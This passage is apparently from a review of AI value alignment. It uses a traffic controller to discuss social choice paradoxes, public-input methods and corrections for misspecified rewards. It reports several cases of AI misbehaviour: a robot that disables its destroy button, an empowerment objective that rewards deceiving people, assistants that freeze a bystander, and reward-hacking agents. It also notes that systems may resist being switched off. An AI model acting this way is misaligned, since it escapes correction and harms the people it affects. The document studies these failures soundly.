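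Calculations for other simple cases gave mixed results. The robot sometimes asks people to confirm an order, since they may have given it by mistake. With a 10% error rate, the 2026 version asks once, while the 2025 version asked twice. The robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because they would permanently lose its help.

### When everyone prefers less liberty

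A council might hope to combine people's freedom and their preferences in a single score. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that this can be impossible even if freedom only means that at least two people each decide one private matter. In the version told in Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020), two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. Their preferences are:

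| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

1. Whether Prude reads the book or leaves it unread is his own business. He prefers that nobody reads it, so "nobody" must rank above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or leaves it unread is Lewd's business, so "Lewd" must rank above "nobody".
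3. Both of them would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude" must rank above "Lewd".

A score $S$ consistent with all three judgements would need $S(\text{Prude}) > S(\text{Lewd}) > S(\text{nobody}) > S(\text{Prude})$, which is impossible. The same conflict can arise in a city if residents care about how their neighbours travel. Liberty can't always be added as a term to a welfare score, because guaranteeing private choices can lead to one outcome when everyone would prefer another.

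The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. Prude might agree to read the book himself because he can see that Lewd will otherwise read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. But somebody would have to check that Prude did read it. Zamora Bonilla, in Mapping Ignorance, mentions a 2019 proof by Chung that rights and unanimous preferences can still conflict under more sophisticated assumptions.

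Another reply is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. This removes the conflict here, since the two agree only because each cares what the other reads. It works less well for a resident who dislikes her neighbour's loud motorbike, because the noise is partly her business.

Robert Nozick, also in 1974, argued that rights don't belong in the ranking. People exercise their rights first, and society ranks only the options that remain. Lewd then reads the book and Prude doesn't, even though both would have preferred the reverse. This is the most practical of the replies for a traffic controller, since engineers can put a few guaranteed choices in fixed rules outside the reward and accept that this will sometimes leave everyone worse off. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) reviews exchanges between Sen and his critics from 1971 to 1996.

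A system that maximises only people's power avoids Sen's contradiction because it does not use their actual preferences. As a result, it can reject plans that everyone supports. For example, if every household on a street wants to close it to cars so that children can play, a controller that measures power by the number of destinations people can reach may keep the street open.

### Gaming a measure of choice

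These measures are all proxies for freedom, so a controller that optimises one of them may find ways to raise it without making people freer. The easiest way is to add trivial options. If the controller creates a thousand taxi stops along one kerb and treats them as different places, a resident who can reach nothing else has almost 10 bits of empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham's allowance for human error limits how much a system can gain by padding a person's list of options. Suppose she is 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. With six options, she gets what she wants 60% of the time and her power is about 1.1 bits. With 50, she gets it only 13% of the time and her power falls below zero. Her power peaks at about six options, so a system maximising it would offer her about that many. But six stops on the same kerb count as much as six different destinations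 unless somebody defines the possible goals more sensibly. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate set of goals could lead a system to overestimate how much it is helping.

A controller can also leave every option open and steer people towards one of them. For example, a navigation app that always recommends the route past a sponsor's shop doesn't change the number of available routes. Heitzig and Potham's measure would detect some kinds of steering, such as making a rival route unreliable. But it is based on how well a person could achieve each possible goal, so it would not detect the system's influence on which goals she forms.

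The objective can even reward deception. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people must each decide whether to cooperate, and each does best by doing the opposite of the other. If each knows what the other will do, one achieves her goal for certain and the other only a third of the time. If the system convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and each succeeds three-quarters of the time. The total that the system minimises falls from 10 to about 3.6. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising differences between what people believe about one another and what the system predicts they will do, but they have not tested this.

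Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one user on a small grid while a bystander pursued her own goals. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of ability, and trained assistants with two objectives. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

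| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Any loss, however small, counts under the paper's definition. An assistant with no systematic effect might therefore do worse than a random one in about half the layouts, so the rates near 50% are weak evidence of harm. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence. Those assistants repeatedly froze the bystander when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated her movements as interference, whereas the assistants trained on empowerment already expected her to move at random.

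Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. The researchers weighted the two people equally, and acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

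Heitzig and Potham's formula goes further by giving the most weight to the person with the least power, but they say they have not studied people's ability to influence one another's power. Suppose the controller gives Ben a button that closes Anna's street. By the formula, Ben's power rises at once, but Anna's falls only in proportion to how often the system predicts he will press it. On the republican account of freedom that Philip Pettit defends, Anna is already less free because she now depends on Ben's goodwill. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this account also faces a version of Sen's paradox. The council could still protect Anna without measuring her power, by adopting a fixed rule that prohibits such buttons.

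## Whose values should be specified, and how can they be found out?

Somebody has to vote for a fixed rule before engineers can build it into the controller, and residents often disagree. Suppose the city's residents form three equal groups, and the council asks them to rank three plans for the centre: a ban on cars (B), an entry charge for cars (C) and no change (N).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
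|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | B | C | N |
| Group 2 | C | N | B |
| Group 3 | N | B | C |

Two-thirds of residents prefer the ban to the charge, two-thirds prefer the charge to no change, and two-thirds prefer no change to the ban. Whichever plan the council picks, a majority would prefer one of the others. The council can get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. If it starts with the ban against the charge and then puts the winner against no change, no change wins. If it starts with no change against the ban, the charge wins.

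In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that cleverer voting rules can't fully escape this problem. His theorem concerns rules that take everybody's ranking of three or more options and produce one ranking for the whole group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and its result never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
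- How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting on pairs of plans fails only the first condition. Unlike Sen's liberal paradox, Arrow's theorem does not depend on private rights.

In practice, cycles can be avoided. They can't arise if the plans lie on a scale from lax to strict and everyone likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite. Group 3 doesn't fit this pattern because it ranks the middle plan, a charge, last, perhaps because a charge would keep only poorer drivers out. Discussing exemptions might change the group's ranking.

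The council could also ask for ratings, which show how strongly people feel. Suppose group 1 gives the ban 100 points, the charge 90 and no change 0. Group 2 gives them 0, 100 and 50, and group 3 gives them 60, 0 and 100. The charge wins with 190 points. But if group 1 lies and gives the charge 0, its favourite, the ban, wins with 160.

Somebody must also decide who gets a vote. If group 2 consists of commuters from outside the city and the council leaves them out, none of the remaining voters prefers the charge to the ban. Gabriel and Ghazavi recommend consulting everyone a technology significantly affects, while it is still possible not to build it.

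### An objective that is sometimes unsure

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, concludes that high-stakes systems should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. He doesn't rely on Arrow's theorem, because an AI might be able to compare the strength of different people's preferences. (He also says that Arrow's theorem depends on a need to discourage dishonest voting, but that belongs to a later theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite.) His argument starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several attractive principles in this field contradict one another. One of his simpler proofs works like this, if 100 is an excellent life and anything just above 0 is barely worth living:

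1. Take a million people at 100. Raise them to 101 and add a billion people at 1. The original people gain and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse.
2. Give everyone a welfare of 2 instead. This removes a huge inequality and raises the average from 1.1, so it is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is better.
4. A billion people at 3 are therefore better than a million at 100. But many people believe that some excellent society is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

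An objective that ranks all these outcomes must violate at least one of the principles. Eckersley proposes letting it leave some comparisons undecided. He proves that it must leave at least two undecided, because if it left only one, the other comparisons would together imply an answer. Alternatively, the objective can assign each comparison a probability. If four principles form a cycle, at least one of them must then have at least a 25% chance of being violated.

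For a cycle of three, the limit is one in three, and the council's voting cycle reaches it. If the controller picked a resident at random and followed her ranking, it would have a one in three chance of overruling each of the three majorities.

The theorems don't show that a traffic controller needs such an objective. A system that never has to compare a million excellent lives with a billion poor ones can rank all its real options without breaking any of Arrhenius's principles. Eckersley replies that the same tensions already affect small bureaucratic decisions, and that similar theorems probably exist for freedom, knowledge and fairness. That is plausible, but for most of these goods it is a conjecture.

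Open comparisons can also let a controller make things worse through a series of permissible steps. Suppose it can't rank a bus plan against a cycling plan and may adopt either. It might replace the bus plan with the cycling plan this year, then replace that with a slightly worse version of the old bus plan next year, leaving the city definitely worse off than when it started. Engineers could prevent this by making the controller remember what it gave up. Eckersley lists several options for an uncertain system, such as asking a person, choosing at random or doing nothing, and admits that none is ideal.

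He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not disempower people unless those people threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception could be large, because someone who can switch the system off threatens nearly every objective it might have. Uncertainty about values may therefore not make the system any less likely to resist being switched off.

### Asking people to choose between two cases

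The best-known attempt to collect moral judgments for machines is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and co-authors described in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose whom it should kill. The dilemmas varied nine features, including how many people were at risk, how old they were and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly favoured sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia.

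Ritesh Noothigattu and co-authors then turned the answers of about 1.3 million visitors into a decision rule. They fitted a formula to each visitor's choices, averaged the formulas, and used the result to estimate which option the visitors would vote for in a new dilemma.

The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so even 40 million answers don't represent the world. A society may also have good reason to reject a popular answer. In 2017, for example, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing victims by age. Eckersley adds that cars will hardly ever face such dilemmas. A more useful question, in Eckersley's view, is how much accident risk people would accept to save time, and the council needs an answer to it every day.

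Rachel Freedman and co-authors used paired choices to help prioritise patients in kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors. One group of online participants suggested which features of patients should matter. A few hundred others chose between two patients at a time, who differed in age, drinking habits and other aspects of health. A statistical model turned the choices into a score for each type of patient, which the researchers used only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. In simulations, younger patients who drank little received kidneys more often, and the total number of transplants did not fall.

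Two results from 2026 make such surveys harder to interpret. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) asked over 400 people about kidney patients in several sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same question about 6% to 20% of the time. An AI should follow a change of mind that comes from better reasoning and ignore one that comes from inattention, but it can't tell them apart from the answers alone. The council could ask people who changed their minds to explain why.

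*The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) builds on studies showing that people don't always judge a human and an AI by the same standard. A survey asking what a good driver would do at a crossing may therefore get different answers from one asking what the controller should do.

### Letting people build or try out a rule

Unlike online volunteers, the participants in *WeBuildAI* (2019) had a stake in their answers. Min Kyung Lee and co-authors ran the project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of their own views, either by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by writing a scoring rule. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients and gives them points based on rank. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should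 count, and gave the charity's staff the most weight.

When tested on records of past donations, the combined rule sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, with little or no extra driving. Participants could see which factors the rule used and how their own model had voted, so the rule is easier to challenge than an average of answers from a million strangers.

Adding up points breaks Arrow's third condition. Suppose three models rank pantries in the order X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, Y beats X by 7 points to 6. If Z closes, X beats Y by 3 votes to 2, although no model has changed its ranking of X and Y. This is probably acceptable for a charity, but someone who controls the list of options could exploit it.

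People can also judge a rule by living under it. Raphael Koster and co-authors (2022) had groups of four play an investment game for real money. One player often started with more coins than the others. Everyone chose how many coins to put into a shared fund, the fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among them. The players tried two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate these choices, then trained an agent to design a rule that would win the vote.

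The agent's rule rewarded players mainly for the *share* of their own coins they contributed, and gave almost nothing back to anyone who contributed less than about half. New human players preferred it to equal division and to a rule that paid people by the number of coins they put in. The experiment therefore turned people's votes into a working rule and then put the result to a vote. However, three poorer players can always outvote a richer one, so winning votes is itself a proxy for fairness. The players also saw the effects within minutes, while residents might need years to find out what a traffic plan does to their street.

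### Writing principles together

People can state values for language models in words. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, the *constitution*, and training makes answers that fit the principles more likely. The developer usually writes the list. In 2023, for Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on proposed principles and suggest their own. They contributed over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The organisers kept statements that had support across opinion groups, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it.

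*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard constitution, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its overall performance as equal or better. These results are the strongest evidence that public input can change how a large AI system behaves without making it less useful. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) also treats them as evidence that a public constitution can be at least as legitimate as a developer's, but tests of bias and usefulness can't measure legitimacy.

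The voting rule can change the constitution completely. Suppose 60% of participants support principles 1 to 10 and the other 40% support principles 11 to 20. A list of the ten most popular principles would include only the majority's. A proportional rule would select six of the majority's principles and four of the minority's. A rule that requires support from both sides would select none. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that Collective Constitutional AI offers no formal guarantees about this, and suggests treating the task as an election with several winners, for which voting theorists have worked out fair rules. A proportional constitution could still contain principles that contradict each other, since nobody has agreed to the list as a whole.

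*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes repeated rounds in which participants draft, test and criticise a constitution for a country's own AI model. In its tests, the text stayed stable even when half the citizens were assumed to be malevolent, provided that 75% of the seats on the deciding committee went to well-meaning people. The method therefore depends heavily on how the committee is chosen. If the organisers drew 12 members by lot from such a population, the chance of getting at least nine well-meaning ones would be only about 7%.

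Developers have explored public input more than they have used it. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams across 12 countries, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that such efforts do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted.

A single list of principles also gives little guidance on when each one applies. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a *moral graph* to record this. A chatbot interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a particular situation and summarises each answer as a "values card". Other participants then see two cards for the same situation and say whether moving from one to the other would make a person wiser. The graph stores these judgments, and a method similar to Google's early ranking of web pages finds the cards that people consider wisest.

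For the traffic controller, the situation might be a school street at 8.30 a.m. One resident's card could be about getting children to class on time, and another's about letting them learn to cross by themselves. If parents who hold the first value often come to see the second as wiser, the graph records that opinion might move towards the second, which a vote would not show.

In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive topics, including advice about abortion, 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out on top. This is encouraging, but it measures satisfaction with the process, and the trial did not train a model on the graph. The graph also depends heavily on how participants interpret "wiser", which a participant may use to mean "closer to my own view".

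### Helping a group agree on a statement

Instead of collecting separate answers, an AI can help people look for common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
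2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. An ordinary voting method combines the predicted rankings and picks the winners.
4. Members rank the winning drafts and write criticisms of the best one.
5. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and members vote again.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports a study of 5,734 people, in which participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56%. Groups were also less divided after the discussion. Discussing one question takes about 15 minutes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes how the researchers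 repeated the exercise with a representative British sample, in which groups of four or five discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions.

Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The election uses rankings because people can exaggerate ratings, as group 1 did with the road charge. It also makes visible a value judgment about how much influence minorities should have, since the designers can increase that influence by changing the voting method. They may sometimes increase it by accident. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions their proportional weight, but the revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional weight.

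The machine looks for statements that people will endorse, and vague ones are often the easiest to endorse. Nearly everyone in the city could accept "slow traffic where it matters", which would leave the engineers to decide where it matters. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Jürgen Habermas, after whom the machine is named, never said discussion should aim for it.

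Taking part is still work, because people have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. A million residents could then be included, but people probably won't change their minds if an AI deliberates for them. Some people don't want AI involved at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Those who did join would therefore be a biased sample.

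### Looking values up in the law

Legislatures and courts have been combining people's values for centuries. Nay (2023) argues in *Law Informs Code* that existing law is the most legitimate source of a society's values for AI, because neither surveys nor developers' beliefs provide an authoritative way to settle disagreements. Law also has methods for handling situations that nobody foresaw. A rule such as a 30 mph speed limit covers only what it specifies, but a standard such as "reasonable care" lets courts judge new cases by earlier decisions in similar ones.

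Engineers already use law this way when they turn it into fixed limits, as the Nashville team did with the rule on how fast posted speeds may drop. But most of the council's choices are between plans that are all legal, and traffic law doesn't determine how many seconds of a driver's time equal one of a pedestrian's. The council also makes some of the rules itself, so it can't look up what they should be. Nay accepts that law partly reflects who held power when it was made. The officials who used a motorway to divide Atlanta by race were part of the public authority that this approach would consult. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes, more modestly, that law should complement other methods, which seems right for a city.

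### How the methods compare

| Method | Who takes part | What they do | How answers are combined | Shown to change a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Visitors to a website | Choose whom a car should spare | Average of individual formulas | Only in hypothetical dilemmas |
| Kidney exchange survey | Online participants | Choose between two patients | Scores that break ties | In simulation |
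| WeBuildAI | People involved in a charity | Compare recipients or write rules | Points from each person's model | On past records |
| Koster and co-authors | Players of a game | Vote on rules they have tried | Majority vote | Yes, in the game |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Propose and vote on principles | Support across opinion groups | Yes, in a trained language model |
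| Moral graph | 500 Americans | Describe values and say which are wiser | Ranking of linked values | No |
| Habermas Machine | Small groups in Britain | Write, rank and criticise | Simulated election | No, it produces a text |
| Existing law | Voters, legislators and judges | Make and interpret laws | Elections, statutes and rulings | Yes, as fixed limits |

None of these experiments gave the public a say over a system that was already making important decisions about them. A slower process, without AI, did this for the US formula for allocating donated kidneys. Tessler and colleagues recount how patients, doctors and advocates objected to the formula. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and both patient groups and doctors praised it. The process took 20 years. If AI could shorten it to two without losing the arguments that led people to accept the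 result, that would be more valuable than writing statements people like slightly better.

The most promising approach for a city is probably to have affected people build and test the rule, as in WeBuildAI and Koster's game, and to set legal limits on what the rule may do. Group statements could help the council choose which rules to test. The Moral Machine's format is the least useful for this purpose because its questions are so different from the decisions a controller has to make.

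### Does everyone have values waiting to be found?

All these methods assume that people's answers can supply a suitable objective. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument against this assumption. They hold that when reasonable people disagree about morality, crowdsourced judgments, training on human feedback and constitutions all fail to give an AI's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy.

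Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, trace the difficulty to vagueness. Suppose the council wants streets that are "safe for children". One view is that a precise boundary between safe and unsafe streets exists but hasn't been found yet, so engineers should learn it from people's behaviour. A second is that no definition could capture everything people value, so the natural response is to refuse systems that impose one. A third is that "safe" means whatever a community agrees it means, so the community should set standards for fair results. Dobbe and colleagues argue that each view supplies useful feedback but none can settle the matter alone.

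They would give people ways to object at every stage of development, where they expect different dilemmas:

- **Setting the goal.** The council must include enough people to be legitimate, yet still reach a decision.
- **Choosing what to represent.** A model without pedestrians ignores them, but one that guesses their ages from camera images may misjudge or intrude on them.
- **Training and testing.** A controller can meet its written specification and still cause trouble on real streets.
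- **Using the system.** People need to be able to leave it or to change it. Since residents can't easily leave a road network, their power to change it matters more.

Dobbe and colleagues want to keep open the option of not building the system if objections persist. Their framework is conceptual, and they don't test it on a real project. It also leaves part of the old problem unsolved, because somebody must still decide how much each objection counts when, for example, a wealthy street may send 500 complaints about noise and a poor one five about a fatal crossing.

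The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some choices are hard even for a person who knows all the facts and has nobody to argue with. In *Human in the Loop!*, she calls two options *on a par* if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a councillor can't say whether quieter streets or faster buses would be better for the city. If the two plans were equal, adding a park bench to the quieter-streets plan should make it the better one. But the councillor may find the choice just as hard with the bench, which suggests that the plans were not equal.

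Uncertainty could also explain this, since a bench wouldn't sway someone who didn't know which plan was much better. Chang answers that when people are merely uncertain, nothing about the options forbids tossing a coin, but in a hard choice it would be wrong to decide that way. Many people share her intuition about whether to take a child into care. It is less clear for buses and quiet streets, where residents might consider a lottery fair.

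Chang would design machines that recognise hard choices and hand them to people. A research project at Oxford is developing this idea with public funding, according to the Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. Wang (2025) objects in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents built to optimise several objectives can't identify such choices, and that human involvement is not enough in many settings. Listing every plan that no other plan beats on all counts doesn't identify the hard choices, because the list could include an easily rejected plan that saves one second of delay but causes a death.

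Speed is the other difficulty. A controller that acts every 30 seconds at 200 junctions makes 576,000 decisions a day. If it referred one in 10,000 to the council, councillors would face 58 a day, and the lights would change well before they could decide. People can settle hard choices between whole timing plans, but not between individual green phases.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and co-authors reject preferences as the target in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it, that people can be rational without having a complete ranking, and that adding up preferences is the wrong way to settle conflicts between people. A resident might rank the road charge last because she is concerned for the poor or because she enjoys driving. Her vote would count the same either way, but exempting poor drivers would address only the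 first objection.

They would align an AI with standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. People expect a good traffic engineer to protect pedestrians, treat districts evenly and give reasons, regardless of the latest poll. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the institutions that run AI systems, and calls for "thick" models of value that separate people's lasting concerns from their passing wants. People may well agree more readily about an engineer's duties than about the best plan. But they will disagree about some duties, and the negotiation will then need a way to decide, which brings back Arrow's problem on a smaller scale.

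### What should the controller do in the meantime?

Traffic signals always run on some timetable, and no timetable is neutral, so if the council waits until residents have settled their values, the old timetable's priorities stay in force. The critics can largely accept this. Dobbe and colleagues would resolve in advance whatever would otherwise stop the system from working and leave the rest open for the people affected, and Chang would still let machines make the easy choices.

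The council could start with a range of exchange rates that covers its councillors' views, instead of a single rate. If one plan is best at every rate in the range, as plan B could be in the earlier safety example, the controller can adopt it without favouring any councillor's view. If the best plan depends on which rate is used, the engineers should bring the choice back to the council.

This shows where an automatic decision would overrule somebody, though it isn't quite what Chang means by a hard choice, because each councillor may find the decision easy and merely disagree with the others. It also reveals only disputes about things the formula already includes. If the council has left out quiet streets, every exchange rate between trips and accidents will ignore them, and the controller may report full agreement on a plan that residents of those streets would reject.

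## How can a wrong objective be contained or corrected?

A council can't list everything its formula leaves out, but its engineers know which streets they had in mind when they wrote the formula. If their simulator contained only main roads, the formula is good evidence of what the council wants on main roads but almost no evidence of what it wants on quiet streets. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to an agent that treats the reward function it receives as evidence of the true objective, and relies on that evidence only in situations like those its designers tested.

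### Reading a reward function as evidence

The method starts with a model of how people write rewards. A designer is more likely to settle on a reward function if it produces behaviour that she considers good in the training environment, which is usually a simulator:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, V(\tilde{w}, w^*)\big)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights she writes down, $w^*$ is the set that expresses what she really wants, and $V$ is how good the resulting behaviour is by her real standards. The number $\beta$ measures her skill. If one reward function leads to behaviour worth 5 points to her, another leads to behaviour worth 3, and $\beta$ is 1, she is about 7.4 times as likely to write the first. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable true weights from the written ones.

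Suppose the written reward subtracts one point per minute of delay and doesn't mention side streets. The agent considers two possibilities: either residents don't mind a car passing their house, or each passing car should carry a 3-point penalty. The simulator had no side streets, so both possibilities fit the written reward equally well, and the agent still gives each its initial probability of, say, 50%. On the real roads, sending a car down a side street would save 2 minutes. An agent that maximises the average score sends the car, because the 2 points gained outweigh the expected penalty of 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging in this way ignores the uncertainty that the agent has just worked out. Their agent instead plans for the worst plausible reward, under which the detour scores −1, so it keeps the car on the main road.

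They tested the method in a small grid world where a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer has forgotten about lava, which is absent from the training maps but covers 5% of the test maps. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive across it. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate reading for each type of terrain. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings on lava, and the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

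The robot could also avoid lava when it had only raw sensor data and no label for lava. But it did much worse when software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target and the written reward depended on those labels. The training behaviour that the robot reasoned from was then based on the labels instead of the raw data, which made it harder to work out where the reward was uncertain. A traffic controller could have similar trouble with a new type of street if its reward depends on software that assigns every street to one of five known types.

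This caution also rules out unfamiliar outcomes that would be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They expect the method to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. That would suit a city, because the controller could ask once whether side-street traffic matters and use the answer in thousands of decisions.

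The agent can be uncertain only about things its data describe. If the sensors don't record noise, none of the rewards it considers will include noise, and it may be confident about a plan that keeps a street awake. The model also assumes that designers make random mistakes, so a council that always forgets pedestrians would mislead the agent.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar caution to language models that draft many answers and keep the one with the highest reward score. The method lowers the scores of answers that are unlike the model's usual output. In the earlier example with three timing plans, the harmful plan C beat plan A by only 0.02 points and appeared only 2% of the time, so even a small deduction for unusual plans would have put plan A first. The method depends on a good measure of what is unusual, and it will penalise an answer that is unusual because it is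 excellent.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* takes a set of ordinary actions, such as those a human traffic engineer might choose, ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top part of the list. It doesn't need a theory of what the designer had in mind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the method as a compromise between imitating a person and maximising a score.

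If $D(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose action $a$, and the agent picks from the top fraction $q$, its own probability of choosing $a$ is at most

$$Q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

With $q = 0.1$, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under human control. If harm can't be negative, expected harm can't rise more than tenfold either, and this holds even if the council doesn't know what the harm is. If one human plan in a thousand would gridlock the city for a reason nobody has thought of, the quantilizer causes gridlock at most one time in a hundred, while a system that maximises the proxy might cause it every time.

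The three timing plans show what the choice of $q$ does:

| The system picks at random from | Chance of harmful plan C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 2% | 0.74 |
| The best half by proxy score | 4% | 0.88 |
| The best tenth | 20% | 0.80 |
| The best fiftieth | 100% | 0.40 |

Some selection helps, but too much does damage. The best setting here is close to one half, but the council could learn this only by measuring true value. A quantilizer is one way to impose the kind of limit that Maier and colleagues call for, though choosing $q$ involves the same problem of knowing when to stop optimising.

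The bound is useful only if ordinary actions rarely cause serious harm, because it still allows up to ten times as much harm as those actions would cause. It also weakens when the system makes many decisions. If a controller quantilizes every 30 seconds, a disaster that requires two particular choices in a row can become 100 times as likely, and one that requires ten can become ten billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The council could instead have the controller choose a complete plan for the day, which restores the tenfold bound for each day. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, under the assumption that costs are independent.

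*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Carey splits true performance into the proxy and an unstated remainder. If the remainder can only lower true performance, or raise it by a limited amount, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed result. If the proxy is more likely to underrate good behaviour than to overrate bad behaviour, either plain imitation or plain optimisation gives a better guarantee.

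Carey then trained agents on recordings of people playing three computer games with faulty proxies. In one, the agent had to make a hopping robot move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. Agents that simply maximised the proxy leaned until they fell over, or found similar tricks. Quantilizers earned a higher true score than these agents in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, with $q$ at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball simulator, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. The agents learn from a limited number of recordings and copy them imperfectly, so a guarantee about an ideal quantilizer may not apply to a trained one.

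### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

Developers of language models usually keep a system close to its base policy by penalising departures from it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out how large the penalty should be and what it should measure.

They begin with a definition. People choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want under ordinary conditions, so Laidlaw and colleagues require it to correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy:

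$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{R_{\text{proxy}} - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} \cdot \frac{R_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right] > 0$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base policy, $J$ is the average reward a policy earns, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. *Reward hacking* then means that a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

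$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)$$

This standard is much less demanding than Skalse and colleagues', under which a proxy fails if it misranks even one pair of policies. Average speed on the highway is a correlated proxy because high speeds go with short commutes when humans drive. The correlation breaks down when the automated cars stop on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do for long.

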